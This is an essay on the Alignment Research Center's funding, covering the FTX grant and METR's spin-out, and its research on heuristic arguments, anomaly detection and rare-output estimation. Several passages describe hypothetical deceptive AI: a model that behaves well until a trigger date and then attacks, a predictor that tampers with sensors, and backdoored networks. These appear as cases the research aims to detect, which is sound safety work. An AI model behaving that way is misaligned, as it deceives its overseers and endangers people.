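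The Long-Term Future Fund gave $72,000 for the ELK contest retreat four months before FTX failed, so the grant was unrelated to the collapse.

Excluding funding for the retreat, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn committed $3,429,000, or 2.7 times the FTX grant. Neither reserved the money for theory, and ARC had hired six people that year to start its model-testing team. Even so, the commitments support ARC's claim that others would fill the gap.

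### The grant on ARC's books

The 2022 tax return confirms that ARC set the money aside. At the end of December, ARC had $4,716,204 in assets and owed $1,353,054, leaving $3,363,150 in net assets. Of the amount owed, $103,054 was for ordinary unpaid bills, and the return lists the remaining $1,250,000 as "other liabilities."

The tax return doesn't name the creditor, but it is almost certainly FTX. ARC also seems never to have counted the FTX grant as income for the year. Its net assets at the start of 2022, plus its reported income of $4,466,022 and minus its spending of $1,425,170, equal its year-end net assets to the dollar. If that income had included the $1.25 million, ARC would have needed an expense of the same size to offset it, and its largest expense, salaries, was only $671,392. A reader who looked only at the donations in the tax return would therefore not learn about the FTX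 grant.

The same tax return supports ARC's remark that the decision was straightforward. ARC held about $4.7 million in cash and savings. Without the FTX money it would have had almost $3.5 million, enough for more than two years at its 2022 rate of spending, though it was growing fast.

Cause IQ's summary of the next return doesn't list ARC's debts, but they can be estimated by the method that worked for 2022.

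| | End of 2022 | End of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $4,716,204 | $7,411,763 |
| Net assets | $3,363,150 | $7,134,612 (estimated) |
| Money owed | $1,353,054 | $277,151 (estimated) |

ARC's debts at the end of 2023 were apparently far too small to include $1.25 million. The simplest explanation is that ARC paid the FTX estate during 2023. It could have reclassified the money as income that year and paid later, but that would be strange for money it had publicly promised to return.

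### The return, and what happened to FTX's customers

ARC later added a "2024 update" to its statement, saying it had returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative expenses. If the estimate from the accounts is right, ARC made the payment some weeks or months before announcing it.

ARC hasn't said how much it deducted, though it could easily have published the figure. It spent $30,778 on lawyers in 2022, but that could have covered any legal work, and most of the cost of dealing with the estate probably came later. ARC originally promised creditors $1.25 million without mentioning deductions, so they got somewhat less than promised. Because ARC returned the money voluntarily, it had a fair case for deducting its legal costs.

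No known court filing or settlement names ARC, which isn't surprising because most of these repayments happened quietly. Molly's *FTX Examiner Report* quotes the independent examiner whom the bankruptcy court appointed in March 2024. By then, FTX's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing any of them. One deal alone, in November 2023, was for $22.5 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (2023). ARC may be among these nonprofits, but the passage Molly quoted doesn't name any of them.

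The lawyers had started with the largest donations and worked down, and decided that the smallest weren't worth pursuing, but Molly knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received clawback letters. ARC's grant was 25 times that size, so the estate would probably have contacted it even if ARC had said nothing in public. The update doesn't mention whether the estate contacted ARC or ARC contacted the estate.

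The estate, however, had only until November 2024 to sue grantees, and it apparently never asked for more time. *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired* (Molly, 2025) explained that recipients should be safe from then on if the estate hadn't filed a complaint against them and they hadn't signed an agreement extending the deadline. An organization in ARC's position that had ignored any letters and waited two years might have kept all the money.

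By then, FTX's customers were also doing much better than expected. *FTX expects to return all customer money; clawbacks may go away* (MikhailSamin, 2024) reported that FTX's lawyers had told the court that February that they expected to pay customers and other creditors in full, though they called this an objective and not a guarantee. One bankruptcy lawyer thought that clawback cases without fraud allegations might then disappear, since there would be little reason to recover money for people who were already being fully repaid. FTX's amended plan was dated August 2, 2024 (FTX Trading, 2024). The first payments went out in February 2025, and CryptoSlate's *FTX to begin payout distributions for small creditors on Feb. 18* reported that people with approved claims of $50,000 or less would get the full amount with interest.

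This looks like the situation in which ARC had said it might reconsider, although "in full" meant the value of each account when FTX filed for bankruptcy. A customer who had left one bitcoin with FTX had a claim for roughly $17,000. By February 2024 a bitcoin cost more than $40,000, so full repayment of that claim would buy less than half a bitcoin. Whether that makes the customer whole depends on whether FTX owed its customers dollars or coins, which ARC didn't address in its statement.

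ARC probably didn't have to face the question, because of the order of events. If it returned the money in 2023, it did so before FTX's lawyers told the court they expected to repay everyone. If it did so early in 2024, it knew at most that they hoped to. ARC could have waited another year to find out, at no cost to itself, and a stricter reading of its own condition might have supported waiting. But it would have been uncomfortable for ARC to wait for customers to recover so that it could keep their money, since it had said the money was morally theirs.

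In November 2022, it also looked unlikely that FTX would recover almost all of the missing funds. The commenter who worried about where the recovered money would go was more hopeful than most, and put the chance at about 20%.

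## 2022 to 2023: the move to heuristic arguments

ARC's general-support grants left its theorists free to change direction, which they did in 2022. In November, the month of Open Philanthropy's second grant, they published a paper on how to estimate mathematical quantities without proof. Its examples are about prime numbers and billiard balls, and only a short final appendix deals with machine learning, so a donor who had read the ELK report might have wondered how the paper related to AI.

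### Why ARC left the direct attack on ELK

The penalties proposed in the ELK report each relied on something that might turn out to be false. ARC considered another idea in the report its best candidate, which was to look at the reasons why a model's outputs fit together. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a November 2022 essay for ARC, Christiano explained that ARC had moved almost entirely to this idea over the past year. In the comments on the AI Alignment Forum version (paulfchristiano, 2022), he wrote that ARC had begun with simple options that avoided philosophical problems and complicated new machinery, and had now "given up on the easy outs."

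In the vault, the camera normally shows a diamond because there is a diamond. If people could explain how the predictor's calculations lead to that picture in ordinary cases, they could check whether the explanation still held when the predictor forecast the same picture in a new case. If it didn't, they could tell that the picture had come about in some other way, without having to guess what the thief had done or find a part of the network that represents the diamond.

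So ARC needed a definition of "explanation" that a computer could apply to an enormous network. A formal proof would qualify, but ARC doubted that proofs were a realistic goal even for very simple facts about very small models. Interpretability research tries to help people understand what a network is doing, but some networks may not work in a way people can understand. ARC wanted arguments that a machine could check like a proof, but that gave only a best guess, open to later correction.

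### Multiplying until someone objects

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a method mathematicians already use to make estimates. If they know how likely two events are but nothing about how they are related, they multiply the probabilities to estimate the chance of both, then revise the estimate if they notice a connection. Similarly, their default estimate for the average of a product is the product of the averages. The paper doesn't claim to have invented this method, which the mathematician Terence Tao had described in almost the same form in 2012.

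Two bits, A and B, are each 1 half the time. With no other information, the presumption of independence gives a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 that both are 1. If someone then shows that the bits are always equal, the estimate rises to 1/2, because B is 1 whenever A is.

| Method | Both 1 | Only A is 1 | Only B is 1 | Both 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presume independence | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
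| Add the argument that the bits are equal | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Take the midpoint of what anyone can prove | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

The last row shows a bad method, included as a warning. If nobody can prove anything about the bits, each outcome might have a probability anywhere from 0 to 1, and the method picks the middle, 0.5. The four probabilities then add up to 2, when they should add up to 1 because exactly one of the outcomes must happen. Assuming the bits are independent gives better answers here than refusing to guess beyond what can be proved.

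The paper's main example from number theory is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If x and x + 2 are independent, both are prime with a probability of about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, a number that grows without limit as N does. Nobody had proved that there are infinitely many twin primes when the paper came out, but applying the presumption of independence again, to the different pairs, gives this a probability of 1.

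The estimate has to account for connections between x being prime and x + 2 being prime. Any prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Corrections for other divisors mostly lower the estimate, but all the known corrections together raise it by about 30%.

A correction can sometimes reverse a prediction. The same calculation for x and x + 1 also predicts, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability of 1 accounted for bad luck but not for the chance that someone would notice a fact like this.

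Fermat's last theorem shows a less obvious way the basic argument can mislead. The argument predicts about three solutions to a³ + b³ = c³ among numbers up to a million, but there are none. That would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The real reason is that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a fixed formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Mathematicians noticed the formula centuries before anyone proved the full theorem.

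Christiano and colleagues also looked at a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures, but warned that they had no formal standard to keep them from fooling themselves. Even if the estimate is right, such arguments may be unusually easy to find in number theory. Training adjusts all of a neural network's parameters together, so its parts are probably related in many more ways that an argument would have to account for.

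ARC gave two reasons for wanting heuristic arguments rather than just running the network on random inputs. First, sampling is infeasible for very rare events, because telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples. Second, sampling doesn't show why a result occurs. If a circuit outputs 1 on all of a thousand random inputs, it almost certainly does so on nearly all inputs, but the tests don't explain why. ARC wanted to compare causes, so it needed an argument as well as an estimate.

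### Six properties and a negative square

ARC called the algorithm it was looking for a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and a list of arguments and returns an estimate. A proof checker can leave a question undecided, but the estimator always returns a number, even before it receives any arguments. It also has to combine several arguments, because later ones may undermine earlier ones.

| Property | What it requires |
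|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a known number is that number |
| Linearity | The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates |
| Respect for proofs | Given a proof that a quantity can't be negative, the estimate isn't negative either |
| Irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on the quantity changes nothing |
| Repetition and order | Repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing |
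| Presumption of independence | If no argument connects two quantities, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates |

They knew of no estimator that had all six properties. The two about irrelevant arguments and independence were informal, because nobody had defined "irrelevant" or "connects."

Their best attempt, cumulant propagation, goes through a calculation step by step, tracking the average of each intermediate value and how chosen groups of values vary together. An argument lists the groups to track, and the method assumes every other group has no joint effect. The method satisfies everything in the table except respect for proofs.

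To reproduce the failure, let X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose it is 0.9 for X and Y and also for Y and Z, but nobody has calculated it for X and Z, so the method assumes 0. When the method estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)², the squared terms contribute 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 and the two known covariances each subtract 3.6. The result is −1.2, but the average of a square can't be negative.

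The mistake is setting the missing covariance between X and Z to 0. Both are closely correlated with Y, so they must be somewhat correlated with each other. Guessing 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for that covariance raises the estimate to 0.42, a possible value. This works for pairs in a small example, but the researchers knew of no fast way to make such guesses for larger groups. They could have replaced every negative answer with 0, but that would lose information and break linearity.

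A good estimator can also give misleading estimates. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, so the first estimate of their sum is 0. Someone proves that A is +1, and the estimate rises to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and the valid argument has made the estimate worse. Someone can do this on purpose by looking through many terms and mentioning only the positive ones. Debate doesn't solve the problem, since one side may have fewer but larger terms to point to, and so gain more from each argument.

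Cherry-picking matters because ARC hoped that computers would eventually search for the arguments. In an interview with Filan (2023), Xu suggested giving the estimator everything the search had looked at, including what it discarded. The search's choice to look at a value can't depend on that value, so on average it shouldn't push the estimate up or down. In a later overview, ARC still listed cherry-picking among the problems it was working on.

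### Back to the vault

ARC proposed using these arguments for mechanistic anomaly detection, which would look for something unusual in how the network arrived at its output. Ordinary anomaly detection looks only at the measurements themselves. A factory, for example, might reject any part whose measurements are far from the average. That wouldn't help in the vault, where a successful theft looks normal on camera.

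Developers would collect cases where the diamond appears safe and they are confident it is. They would then find a heuristic argument for why the predictor's forecasts show a diamond in those cases. Suppose the argument is that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect-looking fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same, but the argument no longer applies because the light is now reflecting off different atoms.

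A complete explanation might cover tampering too, because a good predictor accounts for the possibility that cameras fail. So the Alignment Research Center proposed testing partial explanations. Suppose real diamonds account for 99.99% of the training cases in which the diamond appears safe, and tampering could account for the other 0.01%. If the developers accept any partial explanation that covers at least 99.9% of these cases, one acceptable explanation leaves out tampering. That explanation can't account for a new case that depends on tampering. The method then raises an alarm, because it does so whenever at least one acceptable explanation fails.

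The same method might catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only until it can get away with behaving badly. Xu's example was an AI that checks the date and attacks people on day 50, after training that ended on day 40. Any explanation of its good behavior in training has to include the fact that the date was always before day 50. On day 50 that is no longer true, so the developers could get a warning without knowing what the AI was about to do.

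ARC divided the work into defining explanations, using them to detect anomalies, and finding them automatically. In late 2022, it was spending about a third of its research time on each of the first two. Christiano thought there was a good chance that no method could find the explanations.

### What counts as a different reason

The plan also required distinguishing the normal reason from a different one, but ARC had no definition of the difference. Xu told Filan, "I don't really know what I mean by mechanism."

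A strict definition would raise too many alarms. If all the training data came from before 2024, the date alone would make every later case look new. Xu thought this was manageable while the world stayed much the same, because people could inspect each alarm and add harmless cases to an approved list. The problem would be much worse for an AI that had to do something new. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, a clever defense against the first robber might look as suspicious as tampering with the camera. Vaniver, a forum reader, thought important cases were typically like this. For example, a new cancer drug can't cure a patient "for the normal reason" if nothing has cured that cancer before.

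Christiano replied that the patient should look healthy on camera for the normal reason, that they are healthy, but could be healthy for any reason. ARC's idea was to use more than one sensor to separate the reason the patient looks healthy from the reason they are healthy.

Suppose a camera and a scale each report a diamond in half the training cases. If the reports were unrelated, both sensors would report one in a quarter of the cases. They both do so in half, so an explanation has to include the diamond, which connects them. If an AI builds a wall that stops a robber, the diamond stays in place and affects both sensors through the usual connection, so the wall would pass the test. If someone tampers with the camera and then with the scale, each act explains one sensor's report. But the two kinds of tampering hardly ever happened together in training, so a partial explanation can leave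 that combination out and still cover almost all the training cases, and the tampering would fail the test.

Filan objected that an AI that wants both sensors to report a diamond is also a common cause of both reports. Xu answered that the explanation would have to cover how the AI affected each sensor, and those would again be two separate acts, but he admitted that the area was confusing. The objection seems strong, because ARC was worried about a capable system that coordinates its tampering. ARC had mostly set the two-sensor idea aside until it understood explanations better.

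Another forum reader, Ramana Kumar, doubted that explanations would separate the cases. A predictor might use an idea similar to the human one of the same object staying in place, but which matches it only in training and differs later. The usual explanation would then still hold after the diamond had gone. Christiano couldn't construct a case like this, thought it probably couldn't happen and asked for concrete examples.

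Kumar then called the approach unfalsifiable. He argued that a counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is gone even though the usual explanation still applies, and that ARC seemed to define "knows" in a way that ruled this out. paulfchristiano replied that people could look for any plausible case of a model carrying out a complex plan to tamper with the sensors that no heuristic argument could distinguish from normal behavior. Once the method was finished, they could also test it on real networks. He compared this to a three-step plan whose last step is hard to judge until the first is finished. His reply answers the charge in principle, but nobody could run those tests in 2022, so a funder was in much the same position as if no test existed.

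Christiano offered a mathematical version of the question that people could work on immediately. A simple test for primes asks whether dividing xⁿ by n leaves the same remainder as dividing x by n. Every prime n passes, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561. These numbers pass for a different reason, and there is a fast way to tell them from the primes. Christiano knew of no example with two clearly different reasons and no fast way to distinguish them. Finding one would be evidence against the whole approach.

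Other researchers later tried mechanistic anomaly detection on language models, using features of the models' internal activity. Their paper, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, reports good results on only some of the tasks. ARC now gives the idea a smaller role, describing it in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* as an optional part of its current plan.

### The matrix completion prize

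On May 3, 2023, ARC offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two problems closely related to the negative square. A covariance matrix is a square grid that lists the covariance of every pair of variables, with their variances along the diagonal. It is valid, or positive semidefinite, if no weighted sum of the variables has a negative variance. Completing a matrix here means filling in its missing entries so that it is valid. In the example with X, Y and Z, the missing entry could be anything from 0.62 to 1, so ARC's default of 0 was wrong.

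The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* described two problems. The first was to decide whether a grid with missing entries has any valid completion. The second was to find a valid completion, given the data behind the covariances and a few of the covariances themselves. Both had to be solved in roughly as many steps as the number of variables times the number of known entries. With 1,000 variables and 5,000 known entries, that is about 5 million steps, while calculating all the covariances in the ordinary way takes about a billion. ARC would also pay for a proof that no method could be that fast, if the proof relied on an assumption already in the literature.

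ARC wanted the answer because this was one of the simplest cases in which it had no reasonable fast estimator. The problem comes from a two-layer calculation that only multiplies and adds, which is far simpler than a neural network. If ARC couldn't estimate the variance of that calculation's outputs without calculating every covariance, it had little reason to expect success with a real neural network.

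The offer stood for three months. ARC expected a correct solution to be about as easy to check as a paper at a leading computer science conference, so the judges wouldn't need to make fuzzy decisions as they had in the ELK contest. Nobody solved either problem. The Alignment Research Center's *Matrix completion prize results* lists three partial awards of $500 each: one to Elad Hazan for solving a related problem, one to Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos for their analysis, and one to Shalev Ben-David for reducing the question to calculating a known mathematical quantity. The total of $1,500 was about half a percent of what ARC awarded in the ELK contest.

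ARC concluded that the problems were hard and that it probably hadn't overlooked a simple solution. It stopped expecting an estimator to fill in the whole grid correctly from the start. Under the weaker requirement, −1.2 would be an acceptable first estimate, as long as the estimator raised it to 0 or above once someone proved that this combination couldn't be negative.

ARC had hoped that once an estimator received a general proof that a function is never negative, its estimates would be nonnegative for every input. Eric Neyman, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, proved that no fast estimator can do this and meet ARC's other requirements unless P = PP, which would mean that computers could quickly solve counting problems that most computer scientists believe take an enormous amount of time. So ARC now asked only that the estimator respect a proof about the particular input. Neyman returned to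 linearity and respect for proofs in a chapter of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). ARC also kept changing its list of properties. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors.

These results were useful because they saved ARC from looking for something that probably doesn't exist, and because an outside mathematician could check Neyman's proof. But they concerned the definition of an estimator, which was only the start of the plan.

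### What a funder could see by the end of 2023

At the end of 2023, a funder looking at ARC's theory program could read the 2022 paper and its accompanying essays, and could see that nobody had won the full matrix prize. ARC later reported the two hires and five visiting researchers in its tax return. It had published little on the subject since its main work in late 2022, but in the prize results it promised a fuller research update for 2024.

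Otherwise, a funder had to rely on the researchers' own accounts of their progress. Xu told Filan in July 2023 that the first quarter had been "a bit rough" but that the year so far had gone about as expected. ARC had stated precisely what a good estimator should do for one simple class of calculations. It had also replaced cumulant propagation with a slightly different method that was more accurate on most of the examples ARC had tried. Those would be real advances, but a donor would have needed to ask for the details to judge them.

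ARC had no method that worked on a real network, so it had none to show outsiders. Its staff wrote code to check how accurate their estimators were on mathematical problems, but Xu didn't think this really counted as experimental work.

ARC had, however, described tests that a funder could have understood. In one, an attacker gives a network a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally unless its input contains a hidden trigger. The defender must choose a method for detecting inputs with the trigger before the attacker chooses the backdoor. Christiano liked this test because it is easy to tell whether a method works, and because people can build backdoors into very small models. But ARC was concentrating on theory and expected other groups to do much of the experimental work. Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, was working on toy tests of this kind in 2023, though Xu didn't know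 how they were going.

Xu thought the most likely outcome was "we just get nothing." He gave a one-in-seven chance that everything would work out roughly as ARC hoped within about five years. In early 2022 he had put the chance of solving ELK at one in three. The two estimates cover slightly different outcomes, but a donor who followed both would have had reason to think the work had turned out harder than it looked. By July 2023 he had been quoting the one-in-seven figure for several months and put the time remaining at about four and a half years, until around the start of 2028.

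## 2022 to 2024: theory and model evaluations in one set of accounts

While ARC's theorists were still looking for a method that worked on a real network, a second ARC team, ARC Evals, led by Beth Barnes, was testing AI companies' newest models before their release. ARC reported the two teams' finances together. In 2023 it raised just over $10 million, more than twice as much as the year before, but spent less than $1 million directly on theory. ARC's totals for these years are therefore much too high to use as estimates of the theory program's funding.

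### A team with results to show

ARC had eight employees in 2022, according to Intellispect, a site that reproduces charity filings. The six people ARC hired for evaluations that year therefore probably already outnumbered the theorists.

The theorists wanted a way to explain why any model acts as it does, while Barnes's team tested what particular models could do by giving them realistic tasks to carry out on their own. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, supported the team. It hoped the work would show what dangerous misalignment might look like and how far away it was, and would produce measurements that AI companies could base commitments on.

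In March 2023 the team published *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (METR, 2023), which described its tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. In its tax return, ARC called its testing that year "exploratory" but also reported that companies and policymakers had taken up a framework it proposed for preventing harm. In early 2024 the team released methods and open-source software for testing how well models can act autonomously, and it helped Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others develop risk policies.

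A funder could check within months whether a company had given the team access to a model or adopted a policy, but had no comparable way to assess the work on heuristic estimators. Such access or policies would not prove that the tests made AI safer.

Evaluations also cost much more than theory. ARC spent $1,092,067 on research contractors in 2023, more than all of theory's direct costs. Most of that must have been for evaluations, because more than half of theory's spending went to pay two theorists, Jacob Hilton and Mark Xu.

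### The totals

These are the figures ARC reported to the tax authorities for the whole organization:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $4,466,022 | $1,425,170 | $3,363,150 |
| 2023 | $10,043,597 | $6,272,135 | $7,134,612 |
| 2024 | $5,219,369 | $9,054,183 | $3,299,798 |

The latest return on Siviq, which publishes data from such filings, is for 2024. ARC usually files in mid-November, so it may have filed its 2025 return only a few weeks ago.

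In the table, ARC appears to grow quickly and then lose half its money, mostly because the evaluations team arrived and then left. ARC's 2024 expenses include one grant of $4,553,935. Without it, ARC would have had a surplus of $719,121 that year instead of a loss of $3.8 million.

The 2023 revenue included $484,474 in noncash gifts, which ARC couldn't have used to hire a theorist. ARC also received $709,495 in donated services and facilities, which it didn't count as revenue on the return. The filing doesn't show which team used them.

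The employee count can be misleading in the same way. ARC reported 38 employees for 2024, its highest figure, but a charity counts everyone it employed at any time in the year, including people who left in the spring.

### What theory cost

From 2023, ARC reported each program's direct costs, so most of the spending can be separated by program. The shared costs below are management and fundraising.

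| Year | Theory | Evaluations | Shared costs | Grant to METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $938,180 | $4,163,939 | $1,170,016 | None |
| 2024 | $1,880,951 | $2,085,647 | $533,650 | $4,553,935 |

Theory accounted for 18% of direct program costs in 2023. If it also used 18% of the shared services, its full budget was about $1.15 million.

The same method gives about $2.1 million for 2024. That is probably a little low, because theory was ARC's only program for more than half the year and would have needed most of the management by then. Assigning all the shared costs to theory would bring its budget to $2.4 million, and the true figure should lie between the two. Pay for five theorists came to about $1.1 million.

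There is no such breakdown for 2022. ARC gave out $262,000 in grants and awards that year, presumably almost all of it prizes from the ELK contest, and paid Xu $365,792. Together these come to about $628,000, or 44% of its spending. The rest went to interns, the contest retreat, the new evaluations staff and general costs, in unknown proportions.

The theory program grew throughout this period, but far less than ARC as a whole. Its direct costs doubled between 2023 and 2024, when it hired three full-time researchers and hosted about eight visitors.

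### Gifts for one team and gifts for both

Several funders gave money specifically for evaluations. It's easy to count some of it twice.

In the first half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* listed $3,247,000 for ARC's evaluations team. Cause IQ lists $1,846,000 for the team from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, and the Future of Life Institute lists a recommended grant of $1,401,000. These two amounts add up to exactly $3,247,000, so they are almost certainly the payments that carried out the fund's recommendation rather than additional gifts. Founders Pledge may have passed on a gift from one of the fund's donors.

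Giving What We Can also lists $220,000 for ARC Evals from a fund that makes grants recommended by Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. That brings the total of known institutional gifts for evaluations to $3,467,000. No comparable institutional gift was designated for the theory team.

Other donors let ARC decide how to divide their money between its teams. Effective Ventures Foundation USA gave $1.5 million for general support, Open Philanthropy gave its $1.25 million on the same terms, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* included $2,179,000 from Tallinn for ARC as a whole. The three amounts total $4,929,000.

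ARC ran separate public fundraisers for theory and evaluations on the donation site Every.org. It told theory donors that it expected to spend their money on theory, but that all donations through the site were unrestricted. Donors who wanted to give more than $10,000 and restrict how it was used had to contact ARC. The evaluations fundraiser raised $20,544 from 20 supporters, and the theory page lists three supporters.

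At the end of 2023, ARC held $1,146,000 that was legally restricted by donors, or 16% of its net assets, according to the filing on Siviq. This could have been unspent money for evaluations, or a grant for theory or general work that ARC wasn't allowed to use until 2024, since accountants also count limits on timing as donor restrictions. ARC had no restricted money left at the end of 2024.

### METR leaves with $4.55 million

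Barnes's team took the name METR in December 2023, but the financial separation took longer. ARC says the spin-out was completed in May 2024. Barnes's pay is consistent with that date. ARC paid her $75,637 in 2024, about a third of what it paid her in 2023, and ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows that METR paid her another $172,737.

METR described the move in a one-line notice as the end of its "incubation period" at ARC. That suggests the teams had regarded the arrangement as temporary. New projects often borrow an established charity's legal status and administration until they can manage alone. ARC added in its 2023 return that evaluations had grown quickly, had become most of the organization's expenses and would leave in 2024. The growth would have been a good reason to separate, since ARC had become mainly an evaluations organization with a small theory group,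 but ARC doesn't give it as one. Neither statement mentions donors.

ARC's $4,553,935 grant went to METR, according to the filing on Siviq, which gives the purpose as "Program Spin-off." The grant consisted of $4,477,169 in cash and $76,766 in noncash assets, apparently the team's equipment. ARC began 2024 with equipment worth $96,644, recorded $19,744 in depreciation, and had $134 of equipment left in December. The remaining drop of $76,766 exactly matches the noncash part of the grant.

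If METR counted the grant as revenue, it made up about a third of METR's $13.6 million total for 2024. METR ended the year with $5.4 million in net assets, considerably more than ARC had.

ARC hasn't published its reasons for the amount of the grant. Some of the money may have come from donors who gave it for evaluations, and ARC was obliged to pass that part on. The rest would have come from general funds, which ARC had to decide how to divide between itself and METR. The two organizations were closely connected. Kyle Scott was treasurer of both in 2024, and METR lists Christiano as a former technical adviser and board member. These ties aren't improper, and they probably made the split easier, but they mean an outsider can't treat the grant as an independent funder's judgment of what METR deserved.

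METR also owed ARC $490,179 at the end of the year, perhaps for bills or wages that ARC had paid on its behalf.

After the separation, ARC's accounts covered only its theory work. If METR paid its debt, the $3.3 million left at the end of 2024 would fund about a year and a half of work at that year's rate of spending.

Theory received roughly between a third and just under half of ARC's money from 2022 to 2024. ARC started 2022 with about $0.3 million and raised $19.7 million over the three years. In 2023 and 2024 it put $10.8 million directly into evaluations, including the grant to METR. The remaining $9.2 million is the upper limit for theory, since it includes all shared costs and all spending in 2022. The lower limit is $6.7 million, which counts only theory's known direct costs and the money left at the end of 2024.

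### Did evaluations help pay for theory?

One view is that evaluations brought ARC donors and attention that theory wouldn't have attracted alone. ARC's revenue more than doubled in the year it published its tests of GPT-4 and Claude. Its net assets without donor restrictions rose from $3.3 million to $6.0 million over 2023, and spending on theory doubled the following year. A donor impressed by the model tests might well have given to ARC as a whole, and the theorists could then have used part of the gift. The theorists also shared a larger administration than they could have justified for themselves.

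The timing fits this explanation, but the known gifts offer little evidence for it. Funders who named a team in 2023 chose evaluations, so theory couldn't use their money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended general support for ARC in late 2022, then money only for the evaluations team in the next round. Its evaluators may have found the evaluations work more convincing, or thought theory already had enough money. The second gift didn't help theory, except perhaps by paying part of the shared costs.

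Theory, or at least Christiano's reputation, may instead have helped fund evaluations. The large gifts known from 2022 were for ARC as a whole, and ARC hired its first six evaluations staff that year, before any known institutional gift for evaluations alone. In 2023 and 2024, known gifts for evaluations covered only about a third of the $10.8 million that ARC put into them. Private donors may have given much of the other $7.3 million with evaluations in mind, but some of it was probably general support. If so, donors who gave to ARC because they trusted Christiano's judgment on theory also helped pay for evaluations, including the testing of GPT-4.

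The other concern is that evaluations made theory look better funded than it was. At the end of 2023, ARC's net assets were more than seven times theory's direct costs for the year, and a donor who saw only those two numbers could reasonably have given elsewhere. The late filing made this worse, because the $7.1 million balance became public six months after METR left, when much of the money was already gone.

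A careful reader of the same return would have avoided the mistake, because ARC reported theory's costs separately and explained that the evaluations work was leaving the organization. Large funders could also ask for a budget. Small donors and outside commentators were more likely to rely on the totals, but there's no public sign that the totals led anyone to refuse to support theory.

The totals are certainly distorted, but the idea that evaluations helped theory is a plausible guess. ARC could settle whether they did by publishing the gifts it received in these years and the purpose of each.

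## 2024 to mid-2025: measurable tasks, criticism and smaller grants

Christiano, ARC's founder, left in April 2024 for the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. METR, ARC's larger team, completed its separation in May, which left ARC a theory group again. Jacob Hilton, who had won prizes in the ELK contest before joining ARC, took charge.

In October 2024, ARC released what it called its first empirical paper, which gave donors their first way to compare ARC's theory with a rival method on the same task. ARC's approach beat random sampling but lost to a more ordinary technique.

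### Failures too rare to find by testing

A tester who sees no failures in three million random runs of a model can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in a million. But the tester still wouldn't know whether the rate is one in ten million or one in a trillion. If people use the model a billion times a day, the first rate means a hundred failures a day, and the second means about one every three years.

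Low probability estimation is the attempt to estimate how likely such outputs are without first observing one. ARC argued for it in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), using the example of an AI engineering assistant that might, very rarely, do something catastrophic.

The usual remedy for bad outputs is adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause them and train the model to respond differently. This only works on inputs the developers can find. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Developers who don't think to try that date will have no examples of the bad behavior to train on.

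People can sometimes estimate the probability of an event without being able to find an example of it. A cryptographic hash function, for instance, scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can find an input that produces a particular string, but if we treat the output as random, the chance that a random input would produce it is about one in 2²⁵⁶. ARC wanted to make similar estimates for neural networks, using the presumption of independence from its 2022 paper for anything that nobody could calculate.

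ARC also hoped to use the estimates in training. Developers would describe a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model might receive after release. They would then estimate the chance of a catastrophe across that distribution and adjust the model to lower the estimate.

### ARC's method against the alternatives

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried a far simpler version of the problem, using three small language models with one, two and four layers. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. In the experiment, the model always output the token with the highest score. The task was to estimate how often it would output a particular token when given random input.

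Wu and Hilton used eight kinds of random input, including hexadecimal characters, scraps of Python code and strings of English or Spanish words. For each kind and each model, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs and counted the results. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs. With so few runs, even the most common of these tokens would probably never appear. The original counts are a little rough for the rarest tokens, since a token with a probability of one in a billion would have appeared only about four times.

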